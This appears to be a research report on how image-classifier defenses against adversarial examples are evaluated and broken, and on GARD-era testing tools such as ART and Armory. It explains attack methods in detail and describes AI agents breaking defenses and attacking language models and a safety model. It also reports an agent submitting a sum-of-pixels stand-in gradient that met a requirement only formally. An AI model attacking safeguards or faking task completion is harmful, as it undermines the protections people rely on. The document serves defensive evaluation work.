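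A black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack is a sign of gradient masking. The white-box attacker knows more, so a worse result suggests that the gradients are misleading. The comparison needs a strong black-box attack, though. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All relied on transfer attacks. These typically succeed less than half the time even at their best, so they cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

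A successful black-box attack can also expose a different fault. In one defense built from several models that reconstruct the image, a few thousand random perturbations reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues found the defense so erratic that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting that image until the defense got it wrong.

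Evaluators also suspect that an attack is failing when more steps do not improve it, but an attack that has already converged will not improve either. The loss helps to distinguish the two cases. If it rises steadily and levels off, the attack has probably converged, whereas a loss that fluctuates, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All, suggests that the attack never made real progress.

A very large budget gives a clearer test, because an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed. A paper on a defense based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform gray. If there are ten equally common classes, any single label for the gray image is right for only about 10% of the pictures, so most of the 40% had to come from a failed attack. The paper nevertheless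 took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the last stages of the defense's code, where a series of exponentials and logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations, chose a more stable loss and repeated the attack with each wrong label as a target. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

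Unexpected differences between attacks' success rates can reveal that a defense's developers ran a standard attack in a nonstandard way. In tests of another defense, attacks using two losses that usually give similar results succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The developers had left the sign operation out of their version of PGD, which they later said was intentional. Without it, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be a hundred thousand times smaller when the classifier is confident, so their attack hardly moved on some images.

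### One defense from claim to failure

Tramèr and colleagues describe each of their thirteen cases in the order they did the work. They explain how the defense works, why they chose it, what they first suspected and which experiments failed, then describe the successful attack and its lessons. Earlier papers usually showed only the finished attack. Other developers then copied those attacks to test defenses they did not fit, and counted that as an adaptive evaluation.

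Their case study of *The Odds are Odd*, a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019, shows how this works. The detector compares the classifier's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies of that image. If the classifier's answer is "cat", the lead is the cat score minus the score of some other class. The detector computes

shrinkage = lead without noise − average lead with noise

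and rejects the image if the shrinkage for any other class is above a threshold. Roth and colleagues assumed that noise would affect adversarial examples much more than ordinary images. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 within a budget of 8/255.

The developers had tested the detector adaptively, combining PGD with EOT because the detector used random noise, but the attack still did badly. The results showed no obvious warning signs to Tramèr and colleagues, partly because the developers had reported little besides detection rates. Tramèr's group therefore looked at the two terms of the shrinkage separately.

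Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold for flagging an image is a shrinkage of 2. An ordinary image has a lead of 5, which noise reduces to 4.5, so the shrinkage is 0.5 and the image passes. PGD pushes the wrong label as far ahead as possible and produces an image with a lead of 30. Noise reduces that lead to 20, and the shrinkage of 10 gets the image flagged. EOT makes the image more resistant to noise and might raise its lead under noise to 26, but the shrinkage is then 4, which is still over the threshold.

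Other attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label. In the resulting images, the wrong label barely leads, perhaps by 0.1, and a little noise puts the correct label back in front by 3. The shrinkage is 0.1 − (−3) = 3.1, so the detector rejects these images too.

The classifier was therefore too confident about PGD images, while the smallest-change images were too close to the border between two labels. An image classified with ordinary confidence might avoid both problems. To make one, Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture from another class and recorded the classifier's scores for it. They then used PGD to bring the attacked image's scores as close as possible to those scores, so the loss no longer rewarded an extreme lead.

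This attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images using one type of noise, and a much slower version using ten types caught 10%. The next version of the attack included the shrinkage under noise in its loss and averaged over random draws with EOT. Detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary images. Another group independently found a very similar attack.

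EOT worked here because it was averaging how closely the image's scores matched another picture's. It had failed in the developers' tests because it made an overconfident image more stable, and the overconfidence itself revealed the attack. Matching another picture's scores is hard when the classifier has had adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would do with such a classifier.

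### When an evaluator can stop

Anyone with the model can easily verify a successful attack by checking the altered images, but there is no equivalent check for an attack that fails. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the attack results.

One of the thirteen defenses, which used adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class, held up better than most. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, but they found one weakness in its developers' test. The attack used in that test tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Targeting each wrong class in turn reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

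Tramèr and colleagues stopped when doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts gained only one more percentage point. The defense was simple and showed no signs of masking, and their attack was simple enough that they would probably have noticed a mistake. These are good reasons to think that 37% is near the true figure, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain, and the original developers also had reasons to believe their figure of 55%. Only a proof can rule out an attack that nobody has tried, and most defenses have no such proof.

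### Fixed suites and automated searches

Testing by hand takes time and skill, and the developers of a defense have little incentive to do it well. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, replaces the developer's choice of attacks with a fixed set of four. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the nearest adversarial example, and one is a black-box search that works without gradients. AutoAttack sets its own step sizes, so a developer cannot weaken it by choosing poor settings.

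*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) credits standardized attacks such as AutoAttack with largely solving the problem of unreliable tests for image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues were more skeptical. Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of the same thirteen defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the handmade attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be used directly on a defense that rejects inputs. It seems well suited to comparing ordinary classifiers, such as those with adversarial training, where the main risk is a badly run attack, but it is much less reliable when the defense adds an unusual component.

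An automated search can do some of the adapting. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) divided known adaptive attacks into parts that a program could recombine. The parts include eight basic attacks with their settings, a range of losses, EOT, and changes to the network such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it.

The program first tries removing or approximating each suitable component to find a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tests many combinations of attack and loss function on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats. After finding a good attack, it looks for another that works on the images the first one failed on. It always checks the results against the real defense, because an image that fools the simplified network may not fool the original.

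Yao and colleagues compared the search with AutoAttack on 24 defended models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On 10 models, the search produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically took half as long. The 50.8% gap on one model is a strong reason not to rely on AutoAttack alone, though its similar strength on those 14 models suggests that it is often good enough.

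The search shows that a program can handle much of the trial and error, so Tramèr and colleagues' claim a year earlier that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" was too strong. But the program can only combine parts that somebody has already supplied. Yao and colleagues accept this limit and leave the invention of new parts to experts. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. A developer who keeps adjusting a defense until it passes a fixed test may build such a defense without meaning to.

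### AI agents that write attacks

An agent built on a language model can read unfamiliar code and rewrite it, which a search over fixed parts cannot do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues measured how well such agents break image defenses. They gathered 51 implementations of defenses from research papers, which was slow because most of the published code they tried would not run even after a few hours of effort. They added 24 simplified defenses from Google's self-study course on evaluating robustness, which appear to be the "test dummies" that DARPA lists among GARD's training materials.

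Each agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The researchers counted a defense as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half the normal level. Giving the agent the paper describing the defense did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

The agents worked in the same order as a human evaluator. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on research code. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full PGD attack broke 11. In one case the agent wrote its own replacement for a missing gradient, which just added up the pixel values. This met the requirement that a gradient exist but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found a way around the masking.

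Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. An agent's failure to break a defense is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than an expert's. Attempts were cheap, however, costing $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

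The results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported these success rates:

| | Research code | Simplified exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 performed almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of research defenses that Sonnet 3.5 did. At least for these models, skill on simplified defenses was apparently a poor guide to skill on real ones. It is unknown whether this also applies to people who trained on GARD's sample defenses.

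Some of the research defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this had inflated the scores much, because in the first version of the study even giving the agent the published attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. That argument may be weaker for later models, which are better at using the text they are given.

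Comparable figures for 2026 models do not appear to be public, so the 37% probably understates what agents can now do to image defenses. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) used agents to tune and blend three known image attacks. Their system adapts the attack to each image but does not start by studying a defense's code. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new white-box attack algorithms and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the best of these attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Claudini's developers want this kind of automated research to become the minimum test for any new defense.

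## Armory, ART and the other open testing tools

Testers have to get a defense running before they can attack it, and Carlini and colleagues found when they built AutoAdvExBench that much published research code does not run. GARD's teams released several open tools that make this step easier, and in December 2021 DARPA announced that it had gathered them in one public repository.

### Who each tool is for

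Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he wanted separate tools for people who build AI systems and people who test them. The testers sometimes work for an organization that bought the system from somebody else.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses for developers. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. Besides evasion and poisoning, ART covers extraction, in which an attacker steals a model by querying it, and inference, in which an attacker works out private facts about the training data. A developer can run a ready-made attack on a model, add a defense and run the attack again. ART existed before GARD, which added datasets and evaluation methods. Draper said the program "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public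 Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

Armory is a testbed from Two Six Technologies that runs a complete evaluation from a single file. It takes most of its attacks from ART.

APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed adversarial patches. The patches target object detectors, which both locate and name the objects in an image. Each patch is designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there.

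APRICOT's patches are photographed, so a tester cannot change them to counter a new defense, and the dataset supports only fixed attacks. Its creators designed the patches against three detectors. In *Scenarios*, a guide to Armory's standard tests, the developers therefore urged GARD's teams to build their defenses on one of those three, to keep the test as close to white-box as possible. A later dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, has green screens where the patches would go and a record of the lighting. A tester can design a new patch against the defended detector and render it into the scene as if it were printed. This allows adaptive attacks, but the tester has to simulate the printing that made APRICOT realistic.

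Google's self-study repository is for people learning to evaluate defenses. Its exercises are the "test dummies" described earlier. These are known to be broken, so a learner whose attack fails knows that the attack is at fault.

### One Armory run

In one of Armory's scenarios, from June 2020, a model classifies overhead photographs into 45 types of scene. A human operator either watches the system passively or doesn't watch it at all.

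The attacker may want any wrong label, to evade detection, or a particular one, to draw attention or resources to a place of no interest. The attack must be "universal", so the attacker prepares one alteration in advance and applies it to every image. Armory's developers chose this rule to imitate a physical attack, in which the attacker cannot recompute the alteration for each photograph.

In this scenario, the attacker can either faintly perturb the whole image or add a patch of varying shape and location that covers up to a quarter of it. Neither change should be obvious to a person glancing at the image. The metrics are accuracy, both overall and for each class; the amount of computation the attack and the defense each require; and several measures of how much the image has changed.

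An evaluation then goes as follows:

1. The tester picks or writes a configuration file. It specifies the dataset, model, attack and defense, along with their settings. For the sample defense in this scenario, the file calls for JPEG compression at a quality of 50.
2. The tester gives Armory the file with a one-line command. Armory starts a container, which is a sealed software environment with fixed versions of the machine-learning libraries. It also makes the tester's working folder available inside the container, so that the run can use the tester's own code.
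3. The scenario program reads the file and loads the images and the model. Here the model is a network that developers first trained on ImageNet and then on 500 overhead photographs of each type.
4. The program sets up the attack and the defense. Armory's developers wrote every attack and defense as a subclass of the corresponding ART class, so all attacks accept the same commands, and so do all defenses. To try a different one, the tester edits the file.
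5. Armory calculates the metrics, saves them in an output folder and removes the container. It can also save a chosen number of original and altered images, which lets the tester check whether the changes really are inconspicuous.

Armory's developers published results for this scenario. The undefended model was right on 93% of ordinary images and 6% of images with the universal perturbation. With JPEG compression, the figures were 92% and 40%. The improvement from 6% to 40% doesn't show how well compression would resist an attack designed to defeat it, because the developers computed the perturbation on the undefended model and then tested it on the defended one. They called this a "grey-box" attack, and it is the same as the oblivious attack on the digit detector described earlier.

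JPEG compression has a DFOM of 0.39 on these figures, which would have met one of GARD's two Phase 1 targets, a DFOM of 0.3, but the attacker did not account for the compression. The attacker ignored it in the patch test too, yet compression did not improve accuracy, which was 23% without it and 21% with it.

### What a standard interface can do

The main benefit is repeatable comparison. A tester can change the defense while keeping the images, model, attack and software versions the same, so any difference in accuracy probably comes from the defense. A shared interface also saves a lot of work. If ten attacks and ten defenses each have their own conventions, a tester may need connecting code for 100 pairs, whereas with a common convention the tester adapts each of the twenty once.

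Comparing results still depends on evaluators making the same choices. In the overhead-image scenario, Armory's developers set a maximum patch size but told evaluators to use their judgment about the perturbation budget. Two laboratories could follow the instructions, choose different budgets and report different accuracies for the same defense. The speech-recognition scenario is stricter because it sets a numerical limit on how loud the added noise may be.

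Even with shared conventions, some attacks do not work with some defenses. The sample defense for speech was MP3 compression, and one of the three standard attacks was incompatible with it. The developers left those results blank and explained why. A less careful evaluator might have recorded the attack as a failure, which would have made the defense look robust.

The larger limit is that a toolbox contains only attacks somebody has already written, so the tester still has to devise any adaptive attack. Armory makes such an attack easier to run, because the tester can write it as an ART subclass and name it in the configuration file without changing anything else. Testers can also write a new scenario if the existing ones do not fit the defense or the threat model.

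### What Armory's developers promised about adaptive attacks

GARD's evaluators apparently intended to run adaptive attacks on the defenses. The early-2022 edition of the guide is better evidence of this than anything in DARPA's solicitation, because ten of its eleven main scenarios include a statement that evaluators "will" run such attacks. The exception is APRICOT, where the photographs rule them out.

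It is evidence only of a plan, though. The developers did not label any of the results in the guide as adaptive. In a later edition of Armory's *Scenarios*, with updates from October 2022, they kept the reference to adaptive attacks for image classification and speaker identification and dropped it from the other eight scenarios. They gave no reason, but they may have been tidying up, since a promise to GARD's teams would mean little to an outside user. The log for version 0.16.0 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* includes the transfer of a tutorial on adaptive attacks, so they had not lost interest in the subject.

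### The tools in 2026

ART is still widely used, but its development has slowed. The latest version in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listing is 1.20.1, from July 2025, with about 28,000 downloads in 30 days, including automated downloads by other software. IBM's team leads development, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page shows changes to the code as late as December 2025.

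ART also has a serious security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry, the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, loads saved models unsafely. An attacker can hide code in a model file, and the code runs when someone loads the file to test the model's robustness. Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) dates the report to May 2026 and listed no fixed version as of July. The flaw affects only people who use that component, but it is worst for those who test models from outsiders, the users Draper had in mind for Armory.

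The original Armory testbed appears to be dormant. Two Six released version 0.19.0 in October 2023 for GARD's eighth evaluation and followed it with two small bug fixes. The last fix is more than two years old, and Ecosyste.ms lists nothing newer. Both fixes dealt with outdated references to NumPy, the numerical library Armory depends on. Unmaintained research code breaks this way, and running it in a container only delays the problem until someone needs newer libraries.

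Two Six has written a successor called armory-library, but it does much less. Armory's *Getting Started* guide lists support for only image classification and object detection, so speech and video tracking are gone. The guide is also unfinished. One explanation reads, in full, "For this dataset we need a adapter because ????" Draper hoped that a community would outlast DARPA's funding. ART, which IBM backed before the program began, has one to some extent, but there is little sign of one for Armory.

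APRICOT and Google's exercises are fixed collections, so the lack of new versions matters less.

None of these tools is a strong choice for language models. Armory's successor does not support them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) rates ART's coverage of attacks on language models and agents as partial, and describes two tools that specialize in such attacks. Garak scans a model for weaknesses to about 100 kinds of attack, and PyRIT automates attacks over several turns of conversation.

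### Tools for government testers

The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) now uses some of GARD's software. Armory's developers describe an early version of Armory's successor library as the "JATIC armory replacement", and it can load models from a JATIC toolbox. NIST also has a testbed, Dioptra, for this kind of work.

The HEART library adapts ART's attacks and defenses for military testers, and it too has components named after JATIC. Its *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional tester, Amelia, who has to evaluate a model that detects people and vehicles in drone images.

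Amelia attacks the model with PGD and then adds JPEG compression. The model's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds and labels objects, rises from 0.085 under attack to 0.274. As in Armory's published example, she computes the attack on the undefended model. According to the tutorial, she should ideally attack the complete system, but gradients do not pass back through the compression. BPDA solves this problem by using a smooth stand-in for the compression.

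The attack is also weak because its settings allow only one step of 0.01, so it can use at most a third of the threat model's 0.03 budget. A score of 0.274 under this attack is very poor evidence of how the defended model would do against a competent attacker.

Amelia then tries what the writers call an adaptive attack. She reasons that compression removes faint changes spread over the whole image but not a strong pattern in one place, so she switches to a patch. This uses knowledge of the defense, and Armory's results for overhead photographs support her reasoning. But she optimizes the patch against the undefended detector, so the optimization doesn't account for compression. By the standard Tramèr and colleagues set, this would be a sensible first guess but not yet an adaptive attack.

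The tutorial's code doesn't test the guess either. The boxes it draws on the patched picture come from the undefended detector's output on the original picture, and it never runs the defended detector on the patched one. Amelia concludes that the patch worked, which is probably true, but her experiment doesn't show it.

Judging HEART by one beginner's tutorial would be unfair. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* warns that a defended model can still be vulnerable, and HEART's *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the gold standard and teaches that results depend on whether the attack is white-box or black-box. Still, a tester who copies the beginner's tutorial will get a reassuring number from an attack that ignores the defense, and the software will not warn them.

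### Auto-ART

Auto-ART, an open-source framework that independent researcher Abhijit Talluri released in 2026, is meant to catch some of these mistakes automatically. Talluri says it includes more than 50 attacks, some of them on language models and agents, and 28 defenses. Auto-ART makes two quick checks before running any attacks.

The first check estimates robustness without an attack. It compares the average distance between classes in the network's last internal layer with the spread within each class:

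RDI = (distance between classes − spread within classes) / distance between classes

If the classes are 10 units apart and the typical spread is 3, the RDI is 0.7. Talluri tested it on ten image classifiers from a public robustness ranking. It took about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, and ranked the models in nearly the same order. In the published results, the two rankings differ on only three of the 45 possible pairs. The RDI could help decide which models to test first, but because it involves no attack, it cannot show how a particular defense fails.

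The second check looks for gradient masking. Talluri reports that it detected 92% of known cases, or 11 of 12. However, he chose the threshold for the main signal so that it would detect at least 92% of those same 12 cases. The result shows that a suitable threshold exists for these cases, but not how well the check would work on others.

Auto-ART's gradient signal treats an average gradient size *above* 0.1 as a sign of masking, so it would miss the rounding filter described earlier, which has a gradient of zero. Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and measures how much noise disturbs the gradient, but it needs two of the three signals to raise a warning. A gradient that is always zero would probably trigger only the comparison. Talluri concedes that the gradient signal is less informative for components that are not differentiable, and these most often need an adapted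 attack.

His third result is more convincing. He attacked the same ten models under several measures of distance instead of the ℓ∞ budget the ranking uses. Each model's worst result was on average 23.5 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, and it usually came under ℓ1, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. (In the abstract he describes this figure as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points.) The size of the drop depends on the budgets, because a tester can make any model look worse by allowing larger changes. Still, the result supports DARPA's 2019 complaint that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the trainer had in mind.

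Talluri tested Auto-ART only on classifiers of small color photographs, so its usefulness for language models is unproven. The framework's "adaptive" attack selection uses the results of earlier attacks to choose the next one from its library. That may save computing time, but the library contains only attacks that people wrote before seeing the defense.

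## Which defenses against digital perturbations held up

In four studies published between 2018 and 2024, researchers re-tested 25 defenses in total, attacking each one with knowledge of how it worked. All but one of the defenses were for images, and the attacks altered the digital file, not a physical object. Twenty-three of the defenses were weaker than their developers' tests had suggested. The two exceptions were both forms of adversarial training.

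None of the four studies credits GARD by name, and two date from 2018, before the program existed. The National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation supported *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Athalye and Carlini list no funder for their note on two conference defenses. DARPA partly funded *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The most recent study, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), lists no funder.

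### Transforming, randomizing and detecting inputs

In *Obfuscated Gradients*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them obstructed the attacker's gradient, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros, so a small change usually has no effect and the gradient disappears. The developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. In their own tests, a transfer attack cut the 80% to 67%, further than their white-box attack could, which was a warning sign. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce robust accuracy to 0% for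 the encoding alone and 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%.

Another defense resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its developers had tested it against a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". But an attack that averaged the gradient over random draws of sizes and borders reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero.

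Two defenses used a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to replace a suspicious image with a more typical one. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which its developers had tested on handwritten digits, partly held up, with the attack succeeding only 45% of the time. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce. A perfect version of the defense would leave those images unchanged and misclassify them. The real version resisted some attacks because its search for the nearest typical image was imperfect and sometimes disrupted the attack by accident.

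The same year, Athalye and Carlini tested the two defenses presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference as secure against white-box attacks. One was the denoiser described earlier. The other, Pixel Deflection, randomly replaces some pixels with their neighbors and then smooths the result. Its accuracy on ImageNet also fell to 0% within the 4/255 budget, and an attacker could make the model output a wrong label chosen in advance 97% of the time.

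Tramèr and colleagues then weakened all thirteen defenses they selected in 2020. Some had offered practically no protection. The digit defense that supposedly withstood changes to 55 pixels compressed each image before classifying it. An attack that accounted for the compression needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed against an undefended model. Another defense, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but Tramèr and colleagues cut that to 1.5% with less than a third of the budget.

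The table compares developers' figures with those from re-tests in *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and Zhang and colleagues (2024). Unless marked otherwise, the images are from CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255.

| Defense | Adversarial training included | Developers' test | Re-test | Year of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Yes | 80% | 30% | 2018 |
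| PixelDefend | No | 46% | 9% | 2018 |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | No | 33% | 0% | 2018 |
| Error-correcting codes | No | 57% | under 5% | 2020 |
| Diverse ensemble (budget 0.01) | No | 48% | 0% | 2020 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Yes | 50% | 0.16% | 2020 |
| ME-Net | No | 35% | 15% | 2020 |
| ME-Net | Yes | 50% | 32% | 2020 |
| Mixup Inference | Yes | 57% | 44% | 2020 |
| Separate detector for each class | Yes | 55% | 37% | 2020 |
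| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | No | 62% | 11% | 2024 |

Every defense in the table that kept at least 30% accuracy under attack was built on adversarial training, and the extra component barely improved the result. Thermometer encoding, ME-Net and the per-class detectors were all less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone.

Detectors that look for statistical oddities did no better. Tramèr's group broke the one by Roth and colleagues and a similar one. The second relied on the assumption that no adversarial image could be both stable under noise and close to the border between two labels. The group found such images by searching along the line from the original picture to a confidently misclassified one. This cut accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

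*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested whether nine defenses, four of which Tramèr's group had also broken, worked against an attacker weaker than a white-box one. This adaptive black-box attacker has some of the training images but not the model. The attacker sends those images to the defended system, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, and attacks the substitute. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over having no defense, so hiding the weights would not have helped most of them much.

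### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Developers knew all of this by 2024, so a defense that failed then is more informative than one that failed earlier. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, gives a network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with added noise. It then combines predictions from several of the network's internal layers using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the predictions so that one overconfident layer can't decide the answer, then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers.

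There were decent reasons to believe the defense worked. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack, and the robustness they reported was high but plausible. When they let an attacker change a blank image without limit until the model classified it as a cat, the result had features of a cat, as it does with robust models. They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their larger models. Zhang and colleagues could test only the model that the public code produces, which scored 62%.

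They began by testing the original attack. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on this rigged model. It passed the test only 60% of the time, so it was clearly too weak to support the developers' claim. They then improved the attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
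|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the random noise added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack used only techniques that were years old. On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in accuracy came from computing the attack with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then running the resulting images through the full defense. If CrossMax had been a source of real robustness, images made without it should have fooled the defense less often than images made with it, but they fooled it much more often.

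The first version of this re-evaluation was also wrong, because a bug that Fort found let the attack exceed its budget by as much as ten times. The corrected attack still defeats the defense, but the bug is a good reason to check attackers' claims as carefully as defenders'. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and measuring them with a separate program that shares no code with the attack. The sample was only 100 images, so a figure of 11% could easily be off by several points, but not by as much as fifty.

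### Did the testers pick easy targets?

Researchers who want to publish a successful attack have an incentive to choose a weak defense, and a failed attack makes a less interesting paper. If this selection explained the results, the share of tested defenses that failed would provide little evidence about defenses in general.

The testers' choice of defenses can't explain the results of the two studies from 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested every defense accepted at ICLR except two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Athalye and Carlini tested both of the white-box defenses at CVPR. Of the eleven defenses in the two studies, eight failed completely, one failed partly and two held up. All eleven had passed peer review at selective conferences, so they were probably better than the average defense of the time.

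Two of those failures need qualification. One ICLR method measures how far an input lies from its neighbors, and its developers told the testers that they had never meant it as a defense. The CVPR denoiser's developers had claimed security only against an attacker who was unaware of the defense.

Tramèr and colleagues had more freedom to choose which defenses to test. They picked defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They say that they reported every defense they initially selected. They doubted ME-Net because it closely resembled defenses that others had already broken, but they thought the per-class detectors would survive. All thirteen defenses failed, which shows that the failures were spread over many kinds of defense. Because the defenses were chosen for variety, the result doesn't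 estimate how often published defenses fail.

Mahmood and colleagues also selected for variety, and Zhang's group studied a single defense that had attracted attention because it looked promising. Selection may well have raised the overall rate a little. The rate in the two complete sets is still bad, and I expect the true rate for defenses of this kind to be close to it.

### Adversarial training

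Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every change δ within the budget ]

The attacker seeks the maximum inside the brackets, and the trainer seeks the minimum outside them. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

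Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3.0 on attacked ones, while another has 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training would produce the first set, and adversarial training would produce the second, which performs worse on ordinary images but much better in the worst case.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 for the "Madry defense", DARPA's possible baseline, and could not refute its developers' claims. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by accuracy under attack, listed it at 44.04% in April 2026. Its measured accuracy has fallen about three points in eight years, whereas most of the defenses in the table above lost more than half their reported accuracy in a single re-test.

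One likely reason the defense held up is that it has no separate component for an attacker to remove or approximate. Its gradients work normally, and PGD does find adversarial examples for about half the images. The developers had also attacked the model thousands of times with a strong method while building it.

That advantage disappears if the attack used in training is weak. Cascade adversarial training, the other ICLR 2018 defense that held up, relied for part of its training on single-step attacks, which take less computation. It held up because its developers had tested it properly and claimed very little. They reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the Madry defense kept over 70%.

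### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. Researchers have found faster methods, and three RobustBench entries that focus on fast adversarial training score between 43.2% and 44.8%, about the same as the Madry defense, although they use different networks.

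Higher scores have required much more of everything. The leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10, and a far larger network than the Madry entry. Three entries that share one network design suggest how much the data matters:

| Extra training images | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
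|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training methods also changed between these entries, so the extra images may not deserve all the credit.

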